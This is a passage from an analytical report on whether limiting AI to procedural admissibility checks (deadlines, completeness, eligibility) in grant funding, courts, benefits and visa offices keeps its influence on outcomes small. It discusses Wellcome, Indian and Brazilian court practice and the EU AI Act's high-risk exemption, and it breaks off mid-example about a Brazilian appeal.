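# Restricting AI to procedural admissibility checks, and whether that limits its influence

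## The proposal to confine AI to admissibility checks, and the argument for it

Courts, research funders, benefit offices and employers usually sort cases before judging them. Part of that sorting is an *admissibility check*, which tests whether the institution may consider a case at all, for example whether it arrived on time and whether the applicant is eligible. Several institutions now let artificial intelligence (AI) help with these checks but leave people to make the *merits decision*, which is whether an admitted case succeeds. The argument for this restriction is that an AI that handles only deadlines, forms and eligibility should have little effect on who wins.

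Suppose a biologist applies for a grant from Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research. Staff first check whether a form, budget or letter is missing (a *completeness check*). They then check whether the biologist meets the scheme's conditions, which might include a limit on the number of years since the doctorate (an *eligibility check*). They also check whether the project falls within the scheme's remit, the range of work it exists to fund. No scientist has judged the idea yet. The proposal then goes to expert reviewers and an advisory committee, who compare it with competing proposals. This last step, which determines whether the biologist gets the money, is the merits decision.

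Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* states that the charity does not use generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or code) to assess the quality of applications or to aid funding decisions. Its staff may, however, put applications into a few secured tools "to assess scheme eligibility or remit". Reviewers and committee members may not put applications into such tools.

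This report also uses two wider terms, *triage* and *filter*. *Triage* means sorting cases by urgency or by route. It may exclude nobody, but it determines who gets attention first and from whom, as when a nurse in an emergency department sends a patient with chest pain ahead of one with a sprained wrist. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is building a similar system for legal complaints. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026), Klaudiusz Ryngielewicz of the Court's registry, its administrative office, describes a platform that will gather data on each incoming case and route the case to a single judge, a committee or a chamber of seven judges. A *filter* is any stage that stops, delays or reroutes cases before the merits decision. Sending back an unsigned form counts as filtering, even if the applicant returns it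 a week later and loses only that time.

### Where institutions draw the line

Wellcome's position is close to a common British one. Seven funders and associations, including Cancer Research UK, the Royal Society and the government funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), revised their shared policy in June 2026. In the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, they say that they may use secured generative AI tools to "process" applications but not to make funding decisions, and that human oversight underpins the final decisions. They do not specify which tasks "process" covers.

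India's rules are more carefully drafted. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft published for comment on 3 June, divides court functions into two kinds. Adjudicatory functions apply law to facts to determine someone's rights or liabilities, and all other functions are administrative. The administrative functions include fee computation, scheduling and "defect scrutiny", the registry's search for faults in a new filing. Courts may use AI for defect scrutiny with written approval and under supervision, but no judgment, order or finding may rest on AI output alone. AI tools were already helping to identify defects in electronic filings before the draft, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau.

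Some funders strictly limit the use of AI in judging merit. In *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), the European Research Council (ERC), which funds research for the EU, tells reviewers that they may not ask an AI for any assessment of a proposal's merit, "explicit or implicit". They may not have it draft a review for them to edit, or even check a finished review for missing points, because deciding what is important is already part of the evaluator's judgment. These rules cover reviewers and panel members, but not the staff who check eligibility.

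Not all funders draw this line, and it may move. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *New guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence in peer reviews* lets reviewers use AI to help evaluate proposals, as long as it does not replace their own judgment. UKRI plans a retrospective trial that will compare what an AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. Still, when the research-assessment initiative DORA brought together more than 40 representatives of funders in March 2026, it found that most of the funders prohibit AI in scientific triage, while several use it for administrative matching, such as pairing applications with assessors.

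### Why the restriction appeals

The most obvious reason to use AI for admissibility checks is the volume of cases and applications. The Strasbourg court issued 22,210 inadmissibility decisions in 2024, and according to Ryngielewicz, an applicant can now expect a ruling on admissibility within three to six months on average. The registry credits much of that speed to a single-judge procedure supported by software. It calls most of this software automation because it follows preset rules, and reserves the term AI for systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. India's Supreme Court had over 93,000 matters pending in March 2026, according to the legal directory Chambers and Partners, which lists checking filings for defects among the ways AI could cut the backlog. UKRI wants to at least halve its grant processing times by 2031. To institutions in this position, software that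 finds missing annexes looks like a way to process more files without adding staff.

Admissibility checking also looks safe to automate, because the rules seem mechanical. In 2021 the academic blog Strasbourg Observers raised the question of whether algorithms at the Court might automatically reject late or incomplete applications. Veronika Fikfak and Laurence Helfer, two scholars of international law, have since developed the proposal in *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). They endorse "if-then calculations" for simple registration and admissibility decisions, such as finding a complaint out of time if more than the permitted time has passed. They reject using AI to predict whether a state has violated a treaty. Even for the simple checks, they want software to make recommendations that people can accept, modify or reject.

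The consultancy Technopolis Group takes a similar view of public innovation funding, where it calls checking formal eligibility and documents the lowest-risk and highest-value use of AI. It cites a Portuguese scheme for energy-efficiency reimbursements in which AI support raised reviewers' productivity by around 20%, with a negligible rate of false positives.

Consistency is another reason to use AI for these checks. Clerks get tired and differ in strictness, and an applicant whose form went to a stricter clerk has a fair complaint. Eklavya Dwivedi, an advocate at India's Supreme Court, told the Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* that AI tools ensure "at the very least, uniform scrutiny". Dwivedi was speaking mainly of software that helps schedule hearings, but the point also applies to software that checks for missing signatures.

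The last reason concerns blame more than efficiency, because someone has to answer for a judgment or a grant. Under the Indian draft, an officer who makes a decision with AI assistance is solely accountable for it and may not plead that the system was opaque or had invented something. That burden is much lighter for a judge who used AI only to count the annexes than for one who let it weigh the evidence. Research funders have a similar concern. Newman-Griffis, Woods and three co-authors state in the foreword to *Funding by Algorithm* (2025), a handbook based on the experience of 13 funders, that the title does not mean they advocate automated funding decisions.

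### The argument in three premises

Institutions rarely write out why the restriction should keep AI's influence small. They tend to assert the conclusion. A Council of Europe handbook puts the risk from AI in ancillary administrative tasks at "minimal", and the Supreme Court Observer's article on the Indian draft says flatly that administrative assistance does not determine the outcome of litigation. Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

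1. Whether a case is admissible can be settled without judging its merit.
2. A check that does not judge merit does not change which cases succeed on merit.
3. People who decide afterwards can correct the check's errors.

Therefore, an AI confined to such checks has little influence on outcomes.

*Influence* here means the difference the filter makes to final outcomes, compared with either the same process without any filter or the human check that the AI replaced. The argument for the restriction is strongest when the human check is the baseline, because the institution had deadlines and eligibility rules long before it used AI.

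The effect could then be small, as an invented example shows. A funder receives 1,000 applications per round and backs every one that meets a fixed standard, which one in ten does. A clerk applying the formal rules would stop 100. The AI stops the same 100 and, by mistake, another ten. If those ten are of ordinary quality, one of them would have won a grant. That one is a *wrongful exclusion*, a case stopped by the filter that would have succeeded on its merits. A reviewer then checks the AI's rejections and puts back eight of the ten mistakes. Putting back a case that the filter had marked for exclusion is a *rescue*. The expected loss drops to 0.2 of a grant per round, or one deserving project every five rounds, compared with about 90 grants awarded each round. The funder might well accept that loss in return for the hours saved.

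Compared with having no filter, excluding the 100 applications that really did break a rule loses about ten fundable projects. A defender of the proposal can reply that the AI only read the date stamp, while the funder chose the rule, would have enforced it without AI, and can repeal it at any time.

Premises 1 and 2 would be enough if the check never made a mistake, but it will, so the argument also needs premise 3. If a person reviewed every stopped case afresh, it would hardly matter how the AI had reached its view, but the institution would save little work. The argument is most persuasive between these extremes, where the rules are simple, errors are few, and someone with time and authority reviews the doubtful cases.

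### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 is most plausible for deadlines. Two reviewers who disagree completely about a proposal can still agree that it arrived a day late. Much the same is true of the other checks that Technopolis Group classes as formal eligibility, such as a company's location, its tax status or the presence of a mandatory form. An admissibility rule that nobody can apply without forming a view of the substance would count against the premise, and the European Court of Human Rights may have some. For example, it can declare a complaint inadmissible because it is "manifestly ill-founded". The people who favour automating admissibility do not favour automating all of it. Speaking to a Council of Europe drafting group in May 2026, Fikfak urged the Court not to let AI decide questions of this sort, which involve a high degree of discretion.

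For funders, Technopolis Group describes a grey zone between eligibility and merit that it calls interpretative compliance, where someone must judge whether the costs are reasonable or whether the project fits the priorities of the call. Wellcome's remit check could count as either eligibility or merit, depending on how a scheme words its remit. One could test whether a rule is purely formal by giving the same checker pairs of cases with identical formal facts, one strong on merit and one weak. If the strong cases pass more often, the check is picking up merit.

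Premise 2 rests on the idea that a check that ignores quality cannot favour good or bad cases, so it leaves the contest among the admitted cases as it was. To challenge this, a critic would need evidence from outcomes, but would not need to show that the AI had judged anyone's merits. The critic might find that many of the stopped cases would have won, or that the stops fall mostly on one kind of applicant, such as small firms without specialist staff to fill in forms. A critic could also show that delay or a change of route alters who succeeds even when the filter stops nobody.

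The defender can support premise 3 by pointing to several chances to fix problems. An applicant may be able to fix a *curable defect*, which is a fault, such as a missing form, that can be corrected without losing one's place. Staff can review the rejections, as human reviewers did when Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation piloted AI pre-screening of biomedical proposals. These reviewers should know the rules better than the software does, and should have more time for hard cases once it handles the easy ones.

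The premise fails if the people who decide afterwards never see the files the filter stopped, because they can't correct errors in them, or if they see the files but defer to the machine. Fikfak warned the drafting group about this deference, known as automation bias, and in their Verfassungsblog essay she and Helfer report that training and cautionary instructions have had limited success in reducing it. Missed errors are worse when decisions are final, as in Strasbourg, where the letter accompanying a single judge's decision informs the applicant that no appeal is possible. Institutions may also decide that they don't want the human check. The Indian draft requires reasonable care to verify AI output before anyone uses it, but it treats tools that serve only administrative functions, such as defect scrutiny, as meeting that requirement as a class, without prior verification, once the court's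 AI secretariat has certified them as reliable.

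## Telling a procedural check from a judgement of merit

Premise 1 is that an institution can settle whether a case is admissible without judging its merit. How far that is true depends on the check. Suppose a funder invites proposals on healthy ageing, of no more than ten pages, by noon on 1 March, from researchers who finished their doctorate in the past seven years. It could give software any of these six checks, which run roughly from mechanical to evaluative:

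- Page count: is the proposal longer than ten pages?
- Deadline: did it arrive by noon on 1 March?
- Missing document: does the file contain a budget and a letter from the host university?
- Stated eligibility condition: did the applicant finish the doctorate within the past seven years?
- Fit with the theme: is a study of bone loss in astronauts about healthy ageing?
- Predicted chance of success: how would reviewers probably score the proposal?

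A clerk who knows no biology can count pages, read a time stamp and check for a budget, but deciding about the astronauts requires working out what the study is for. Software that predicts reviewers' scores and drops the lowest-scoring applications is already making part of the merit decision, even if the funder calls the step pre-screening.

A check can also move along this range while keeping the same name. A "document check" may mean looking for a file called "budget" or deciding whether the budget is realistic. The institution's label is therefore poor evidence of what the software does.

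### Four tests

Four tests help to place a check. They are rules of thumb rather than an established standard, and they sometimes disagree.

A check passes the *clerk test* if two clerks, working separately and without assessing quality, would reach the same answer. Two professors may agree at once that a proposal is hopeless, but that is a judgement of quality, not a formal defect. Two clerks may disagree about a page count because the call doesn't specify whether references count, but that rule is just badly written, and one more sentence would fix it. A disagreement that no extra sentence would settle is a stronger sign that the check requires a judgement of merit. The two clerks should be people, or at least independent systems, because getting the same answer twice from one model shows only that the model is consistent.

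The *publication test* is whether applicants could read the criterion before they applied. People can comply with a page limit they know about, whereas a secret criterion may conceal a view about merit. Publication is not enough, because a published criterion can still require a judgement of merit, such as whether a project is excellent. The published criterion must also be the one the software applies. If the call names healthy ageing as its theme, but the software rejects every proposal whose wording is less than 70% similar to the call, the funder has not published the similarity threshold that applicants had to meet.

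The *cure test* asks whether the applicant can fix the defect without changing the substance of the case. Adding a missing letter doesn't alter the science. Making an off-theme project fit the theme means proposing a different project, which suggests that the objection was to the substance. The test doesn't work for a missed deadline, which can't be cured even though a deadline is about as formal as a rule can be. It is better evidence of how seriously an error would affect the applicant. If the software wrongly flags a letter as missing, the applicant can send it again, but if it wrongly marks the application as late, the applicant has to persuade somebody that it was on time.

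The *training test* is whether the system learned from past merit scores or awards. If it did, its output is an estimate of merit, whatever the funder calls it. The "la Caixa" Foundation's pre-screening model fails this test because it learned from past scores. Failing is close to conclusive, but a system that passes may still judge merit. A general-purpose language model has probably never seen a funder's scores, yet an employee can ask it which proposals look weak and get an answer, so its instructions matter as much as its training data. Past eligibility decisions can also reflect judgements of merit. If clerks used to overlook small faults in promising applications, a model that learns from their decisions may do the same.

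Applied to the healthy-ageing call, the tests give roughly these results:

| Check | Would two clerks agree without assessing quality? | Could applicants read the criterion in advance? | Can the applicant cure the defect? | Would the system need past merit scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page count | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the funder allows it | No |
| Deadline | Yes, unless there are exceptions | Yes | No | No |
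| Missing document | Yes, if only presence matters | Yes | Yes, if the funder allows it | No |
| Stated eligibility condition | Depends on the condition | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Fit with the theme | Often not | Only in outline | Only by changing the project | No, but it might use them |
| Predicted chance of success | No | Rarely | No | Usually |

### Hard cases

Checking a deadline can require judgement if the rule has an exception, even though deadlines look like the safest case for premise 1. Suppose a benefits tribunal gives people 30 days to appeal but accepts a late appeal if there was "good cause". A woman appeals on day 39 and explains that she was in hospital for a week. Two clerks will agree that she is nine days late, but they may well disagree about the excuse. One thinks a week in hospital explains the delay, and the other points out that she had three weeks before she fell ill.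 The tribunal has published the words "good cause" but perhaps not what its officials accept as good cause. She can't undo the lateness, but she can strengthen her explanation by sending a discharge letter. A model trained on past extensions would learn which excuses had worked. If officials had been more generous to people with strong appeals, it would learn some of that too.

The rule thus contains two checks, and only counting the days is mechanical. A careful institution might let AI do only the counting. But if a count above 30 closes the case automatically, the woman loses her exception without anyone having judged her excuse. Limiting AI to the count protects her only if a person still judges the excuse.

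The good-cause case also shows that deciding whether an illness explains a delay takes judgement, but needn't involve any view of whether the appeal should succeed. Premise 1 can still hold, but admissibility is not mechanical, and the idea that it was mechanical was a large part of the reason for handing it to software. If the rule allows officials to consider whether a late appeal has any prospect of winning, premise 1 fails as well.

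Missing documents raise a milder version of the problem. The host university's letter is in the file, but it promises laboratory space and doesn't mention a salary. Is it the letter that the call required? Two clerks could differ, unless the call lists what the letter must contain. The applicant can get a new letter quickly, so a mistake costs little if the funder allows corrections, and software that recognises such letters has no need of merit scores. The check takes some interpretation, but it is cheap to get wrong. (A court rule that an appeal must answer each ground of the earlier decision is harder, because someone has to decide what counts as an answer.)

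The page limit has hard cases too. An applicant may stay within ten pages by using very small type, and two clerks who agree on the page count might disagree about whether the text is legible. Nearly all of this problem comes from the wording of the rule, and a published minimum type size would settle it. The applicant could then reformat the file in minutes, and no merit scores would be involved.

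The seven-year limit is simple to apply to someone who has worked without a break. If the funder extends it for illness or care of a child, a clerk may have to decide how much of a part-time year counts. Applicants can read the extension rule in advance, but they can't change when they finished their doctorate, so a mistake is serious. A system could learn the rule from past extensions without seeing any scores. Deciding how much time counts is a judgement about the applicant's life, not the science, so the check can still be separate from merit.

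The astronaut study does badly on nearly every count. Clerks would need to understand the project, and the applicant could fix the defect only by proposing a different project. Developers might be tempted to train a theme-checker on past awards, since those are the clearest examples of what the funder wanted. Reviewers may also score relevance later, in which case the filter has taken over part of their job. A predicted chance of success fails even more clearly, and publishing the formula would not help, because it estimates merit.

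Public benefits are a different hard case, because a check can pass the clerk, publication and training tests and still decide the whole claim. Suppose a family qualifies for a payment if it lives in the country, earns less than a fixed amount and has a child under five. Clerks would agree about most families, the conditions are public, and no system was trained on merit scores. Yet nothing is left to decide once a family meets the conditions, because eligibility is the merit of the claim, whereas eligible applicants in a research competition still have to compete. So before applying the tests, one has to know how much remains to be decided after the check. EU law on AI treats the two situations differently for much the same reason.

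### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The most detailed legal attempt to separate procedural tasks from substantive ones is in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act allows systems that it classes as high-risk, but their providers, broadly the companies or public bodies that develop them, must meet extra requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. One group of high-risk systems is set out in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, migration and justice. Research funding is not one of the eight areas, so a grant filter may fall outside these requirements even if it judges merit.

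Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system is meant to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or detecting duplicates;
- improve the result of a completed human activity, for example by polishing text that someone has already drafted;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, as when software looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading;
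- do preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

These examples come from recital 53, a paragraph in the Act's preamble. Article 6(3) exempts such systems on the grounds that they do not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision, which recital 53 explains as having no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making". The word "thereby" implies that a system affects the outcome by affecting the substance, which is very close to premise 2. But software that wrongly reports a missing form can end an application without affecting its substance.

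In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission calls the exemption a "filter mechanism", though it filters legal duties, not cases. The Commission reads the four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It accepts that a system may meet one of them even if some risk remains.

One of the Commission's examples is almost exactly a completeness check. The Commission says that a system that flags incomplete forms so that they go back to the applicant for correction "could" count as a narrow procedural task. Because the applicant in this example can correct the form, it doesn't cover an office that uses the same software but closes the case when a form is incomplete.

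Another example is a visa office that uses AI to scan files, convert them to text, put them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. That system can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it ranks documents by evaluating them, hides any, labels them "useful" or "less useful", suggests next steps or assesses credibility. The Commission regards such labels as value judgements that affect the later assessment. This seems right, since an official with 40 documents and 20 minutes will probably start with the ones marked useful.

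Preparatory work has a similar limit. AI may show an official the relevant law or internal guidelines, because that is general information. If it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, the Commission no longer considers the work preparatory. Preparatory work must also come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task may take place during it.

According to the Commission's draft, human involvement alone does not exempt a system, because adding a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is itself one of the duties that come with high-risk status. The provider has to show that the AI's task is narrow or preparatory, and the kind of human involvement can serve as evidence of that. Premise 3, that people can correct the check's errors afterwards, is therefore not enough to win the exemption.

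A provider also can't gain the exemption by splitting a system into parts that are harmless on their own. The Commission describes an AI module that calculates only how often people on certain routes overstay their visas. A separate rules engine, which isn't AI, applies those rates to named travellers and picks some for further screening. Neither part is high-risk by itself, but the Commission assesses them together and finds the combination high-risk. A procedural module can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable from the larger system and doesn't feed it outputs that materially influence an individual case. If an institution uses a completeness checker and a scoring tool from the same supplier, the checker's exemption may depend largely on what data passes between them.

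A system used for a purpose listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. By that standard, checking the date of a researcher's doctorate against a limit should not be profiling either, but predicting how well the researcher will perform almost certainly is.

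Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and must register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the assessment, re-examine the classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

### Benefits, visas and courts

Under the public benefits chapter of the Commission's draft, a system that only evaluates a person's eligibility counts as high-risk, even if it plays no part in granting or refusing the benefit afterwards. Eligibility here includes how much the person should receive.

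The Commission finds that AI has a material influence when an office uses it to flag benefit applications for possible errors or fraud, even though a human case handler takes over every flagged application, because the flag determines who faces more scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. It takes the same view of AI that assesses whether an outside body should examine a healthcare application in depth, even where a case handler decides whether to forward it. In both examples, the AI's output concerns only what happens to the file next.

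By contrast, a system that only identifies which office or official should handle an application isn't covered at all. A chatbot that tells the case handler an applicant's age can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case cannot. AI that summarises medical reports can also be exempt, provided that the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This last example is less convincing, because a summary has to leave things out, and omitting the one sentence that proves a disability could do more harm than labelling the whole report "less useful". The exemption seems to depend on the case handler actually checking the reports.

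The clearest example of an exempt admissibility check is in visa applications. AI may check whether an application is complete and properly formatted, and may assign files for handling on the basis of "public and objective criteria". The Commission limits these uses to technical operations that involve no interpretation. The system may not assess the content of the application or determine which procedure the applicant goes through. A similar check of travel authorisation files is exempt if it looks for required fields and documents without producing a risk score, a flag or a triage of individuals.

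A single task can involve both procedural checks and judgements of merit. Software may highlight word-for-word differences between an applicant's earlier and later statements, but it loses the exemption if it evaluates which of them matter. It may also check that an identity document is in the file. If it looks for copied signatures or manipulated photographs as part of examining eligibility, the use is high-risk, because the result supports or challenges evidence.

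Courts get a more generous rule for routine filing work. Using AI to verify court fees, electronic signatures and powers of attorney counts as ancillary administration, which falls outside the high-risk category as long as it doesn't affect how the court decides individual cases. A court may also use AI to classify incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance. The Commission would exempt that system even though it analyses patterns in past case law. But the system loses the exemption if it also makes recommendations on admissibility, "unless only technical checks" are involved, and later review by court staff doesn't restore it. The Commission reasons that admissibility can involve a substantive assessment, and that the recommendation comes close to the final decision and affects it.

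Assigning cases to judges according to workload or specialisation is also administrative. The Commission warns that its view could change if the software also assessed whether the court has jurisdiction, or whether a single judge or a panel should hear the case. The routing platform planned for the European Court of Human Rights would be close to the limit of what counts as administrative if it relied on AI to interpret each complaint. This is only an analogy, because that court belongs to the Council of Europe, not the EU.

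EU rules on settling consumer disputes out of court go further in treating admission as part of the decision. According to the Commission, the 2025 amendments apply to automated steps that influence either the outcome or the decision "whether to deal with the dispute". The body handling the dispute must tell the parties that it uses automated means, and they may ask for a human to review the outcome. Purely administrative or technical tasks are again exempt. These safeguards also cover software that isn't AI.

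The draft matches the four tests fairly closely. "Non-interpretative" operations are roughly those that pass the clerk test, "public and objective criteria" pass the publication test, and returning a form for correction satisfies the cure test. The draft gives less weight to past data, as the exemption for the court's claim classifier shows. The Commission concentrates on the task and the output, so a system that has learned from old cases can still qualify if it only sorts.

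The phrase "technical checks" is the weak point, because the Commission doesn't define it in its discussion of courts. The visa examples suggest that counting the days since a judgment is technical and deciding whether there was good cause for delay is not. But many admissibility rules combine the two. A court that buys one tool for both will have to treat the tool as high-risk or separate the functions properly.

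### The rules as they stand

None of the high-risk duties for Annex III systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management, and describes the rest as under development.

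If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Under the European Union's amendments, the same holds for copies of the unchanged model that the provider sells later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs an eligibility checker in 2026 could therefore run it for nearly four years before the duties apply.

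Legislators also simplified the registration of exempt systems. They deleted two items a provider had to enter in the database, but described registration as still crucial for supervision and public accountability. The provider must still document why the exemption applies, and national authorities can still request that document.

The Commission's guidelines appear to have still been a draft in early December, as far as public announcements show. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* notes that the draft missed its original deadline in February 2026. The European Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gave 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation, with formal adoption to follow. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* found no formal timetable for adoption,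 only a plan to agree the text before the duties take effect. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The examples may therefore change, so a provider that relies on them today is taking some risk.

### Stated purpose and measured effects

The exemption depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and nobody has to measure how the system affects outcomes. Better examples would not fix this weakness. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission adds that a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules simply by writing "not for high-risk uses" in its terms of service while promoting the product for those uses. That should catch dishonest descriptions, but a check can still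 be harmful when the provider describes it honestly.

Suppose two visa offices each receive 50,000 applications a year and use AI to check that they are complete. In the first office, the AI wrongly marks 1% of applications as incomplete. Staff ask those 500 applicants to check their applications again, and nearly all of them resubmit within a week. In the second office, the AI wrongly marks 4%, or 2,000 applications, and the office closes them. If half of those 2,000 applicants would have received a visa, and a quarter of that half never reapply, the second office wrongly excludes 250 people a year, while the first excludes almost none.

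Both providers could truthfully describe their product as a tool that checks whether visa applications are complete. The documented assessment has to cover the intended purpose, why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which exemption condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The Commission's list doesn't include an error rate, the number of cases stopped or the number of people who came back, so the two assessments might be word for word the same.

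There are decent reasons for working this way. A provider has to classify its system before release, when there are no outcomes to measure, and it needs to know which rules apply before it spends money complying with them. The difference between the two offices comes largely from the second office's decision to close incomplete cases, which the provider may not control. It would be odd if a product's legal status changed each time a customer rewrote its procedures.

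That last point is a good argument against making the provider answer for everything, but a weaker one for measuring nothing, because the office that uses the system is well placed to count the cases it closes. Yet when a system is exempt, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to its users or its provider, so a visa office with an exempt completeness checker has no high-risk duty to find out how many applicants it loses. Other law may still apply. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, for instance, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how heavily lenders relied on a score in practice.

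The authorities that supervise the Act could still consider evidence of effects. The Commission wants the four conditions read in light of the principle that an exempt system should not materially influence outcomes. An authority that discovered the 250 lost visas could argue that the second office's system was never a narrow procedural tool. The provider would reply that the Commission itself rules out any separate assessment of risk beyond the four conditions, and that checking for missing documents is one of its own examples of an exempt task. It isn't clear who would win. The Commission can also add to the conditions or modify them, so it could make measured effects part of the test without a new law.

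The 2026 amendments to the European Union's regulation make it easier to measure bias in eligibility tools, which legislators recognised can keep whole groups of people from public services. Providers and users of AI systems outside the high-risk class may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct such bias. Strict safeguards apply, and the regulation expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

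## Court filings and appeals: admissibility rules that need interpretation

Courts use AI for admissibility checks that need very different amounts of interpretation. Looking for a missing signature is close to counting pages, but deciding whether an appeal has properly answered the ruling below requires interpreting a legal argument. A court that rejects an appeal on this ground will still call it "inadmissible" and give no view on who deserved to win. Premise 1 therefore looks sound for signature checks but much weaker for the check on appeals.

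### Defects in new filings

The Supreme Court of India worked with IIT Madras, an engineering institute, on software that looks for defects in electronic filings. A March 2025 answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, described the tools as deployed and integrated with the registry's filing software. But *The silent gatekeeper*, an article by the Indian court-research group Daksh, describes a prototype that more than 200 advocates were using, with full integration still to come.

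The software scans filings for missing annexures, among other things. This is an ordinary completeness check, so premise 1 holds. Daksh worries more about mistakes. If the software misreads a scanned annexure as missing, the court registers the case late, which could be serious for someone near the end of a limitation period. Daksh found no published error rates by case type, language or court, no counts of false alarms, and no way for litigants to ask why the software flagged their filing.

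India's draft regulations on AI in courts might eventually produce some of this information. The Supreme Court of India would count an erroneous output as an "AI Incident" if it harmed someone, infringed a right or disrupted a court process, and would keep a database of such incidents. A false alarm that made someone miss a deadline should qualify, but it would be recorded only if someone noticed the error.

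Courts in Texas use software to decide whether electronic filings meet the minimum standards for acceptance. According to NCSC's *Improving document processing with automation*, a case study from the National Center for State Courts, the software got about 60% of filings right at first. The court tried it on one type of case, and staff reviewed its decisions and gave feedback. Accuracy rose to almost 95%, which NCSC calls better than human performance. (The software was so fast that staff arrived on Mondays to find two and a half days' worth of approved filings waiting for them, so the court now runs it only during business hours.)

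NCSC doesn't give the human accuracy rate or separate wrongful rejections from wrongful acceptances. At 95% accuracy, the software would make about 500 mistakes in 10,000 filings. The court would have to deal with any bad filings that were accepted, but some people whose good filings were rejected may have missed deadlines.

Florida has made such mistakes less harmful by changing its rules for returning filings. Since July 2025, clerks may send a filing back for only seven standard reasons, including a wrong case number and an unreadable file, according to the Orange County Clerk's *Know Before You File*. The filer gets 30 days to correct it instead of five, receives a timestamped copy proving when it arrived, and can ask a judge to review the clerk's decision. Clerks must put all other filings on the court's docket, according to the Duval County Clerk's *Important Notice for All Electronic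 Filers* (2025). One of the seven reasons is that a document violates court rules, and deciding whether it does could still require a good deal of interpretation.

AI fits fairly easily into a system like this. In Charlotte County, Florida, software checks filings for errors and sends doubtful ones to staff, according to Smart Cities Connect. A product from the vendor File & ServeXpress starts by flagging possible problems for clerks, and in a later phase accepts or rejects filings itself under criteria set by the court. The company still says that court staff make the final decision.

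### How an appeal reaches Brazil's Superior Court of Justice

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, known as the STJ, has the last word on federal law outside constitutional questions. An appeal usually gets there like this:

1. A party loses in a state or federal appeal court and has 15 working days to file a *special appeal*. It must argue that the court misapplied federal law, and it can't ask the STJ to re-examine the facts.
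2. The president or vice-president of the lower court makes the first admissibility check, as a guide from the legal news site Migalhas sets out.
3. If the lower court refuses the special appeal, the party can challenge the refusal at the STJ through a further appeal called an *agravo*.
4. The STJ's admissibility unit, which belongs to the office of the court's president, screens most incoming cases. The president can refuse an agravo at this point.
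5. A justice receives the cases that remain, and decides them alone or takes them to a panel. A party whose agravo the president refused can ask for a panel decision too.

The fourth step has become very important. According to the law firm BMA, the STJ received 508,523 cases in 2025, of which 316,153 were agravos against refused special appeals and only 53,751 were special appeals themselves. The court's 33 justices and their staff therefore spend much of their time deciding whether the court should hear a case.

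Curvello (2026), in *Presidente do STJ alerta para risco de inviabilidade da Corte*, reports that the STJ received 260,000 new cases in the first half of 2026, up from 235,000 a year earlier, and had about 318,000 pending. The court's president, Herman Benjamin, called the trend "very worrying" and warned that the court could become unworkable.

### Did the appeal answer every ground?

The STJ refuses an agravo if the appellant hasn't specifically challenged the lower court's reasons for refusing the appeal. It routinely cites Súmula 182, a standing summary of its case law on this point. A project called "AI-supported Admissibility Analysis" aims to speed up this check. *Artificial Intelligence in the Superior Court of Justice* (Oliveira and Pimenta, 2023) explains that the software identifies the grounds on which the lower court refused the appeal, then matches each ground with the arguments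 against it in the agravo.

The project was part of the court's technology plan for 2023 and 2024. The STJ (2025) named managers for it in January 2025, so it was still active then. In a Portuguese account of the plan, BMA writes that the software should "predict" both the grounds and the replies, which suggests a model trained on past cases. The STJ does not seem to have published accuracy figures for either step.

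Much can depend on the second step, as an invented case shows. A bank charges a customer, Ana, for insurance that she says she never knowingly bought. The state court finds that the charge appeared in small print on the back of a form she signed, and rules that this was adequate notice. Ana files a special appeal, arguing that federal consumer law requires more than small print. The vice-president of the state court refuses it solely on the ground that whether the bank gave Ana notice is a question of fact, and Súmula 7 bars the STJ from re-examining facts.

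Ana's lawyer writes in the agravo that the dispute is over whether the law treats small print as notice, not over what the form said or where the charge appeared. The lawyer does not mention Súmula 7.

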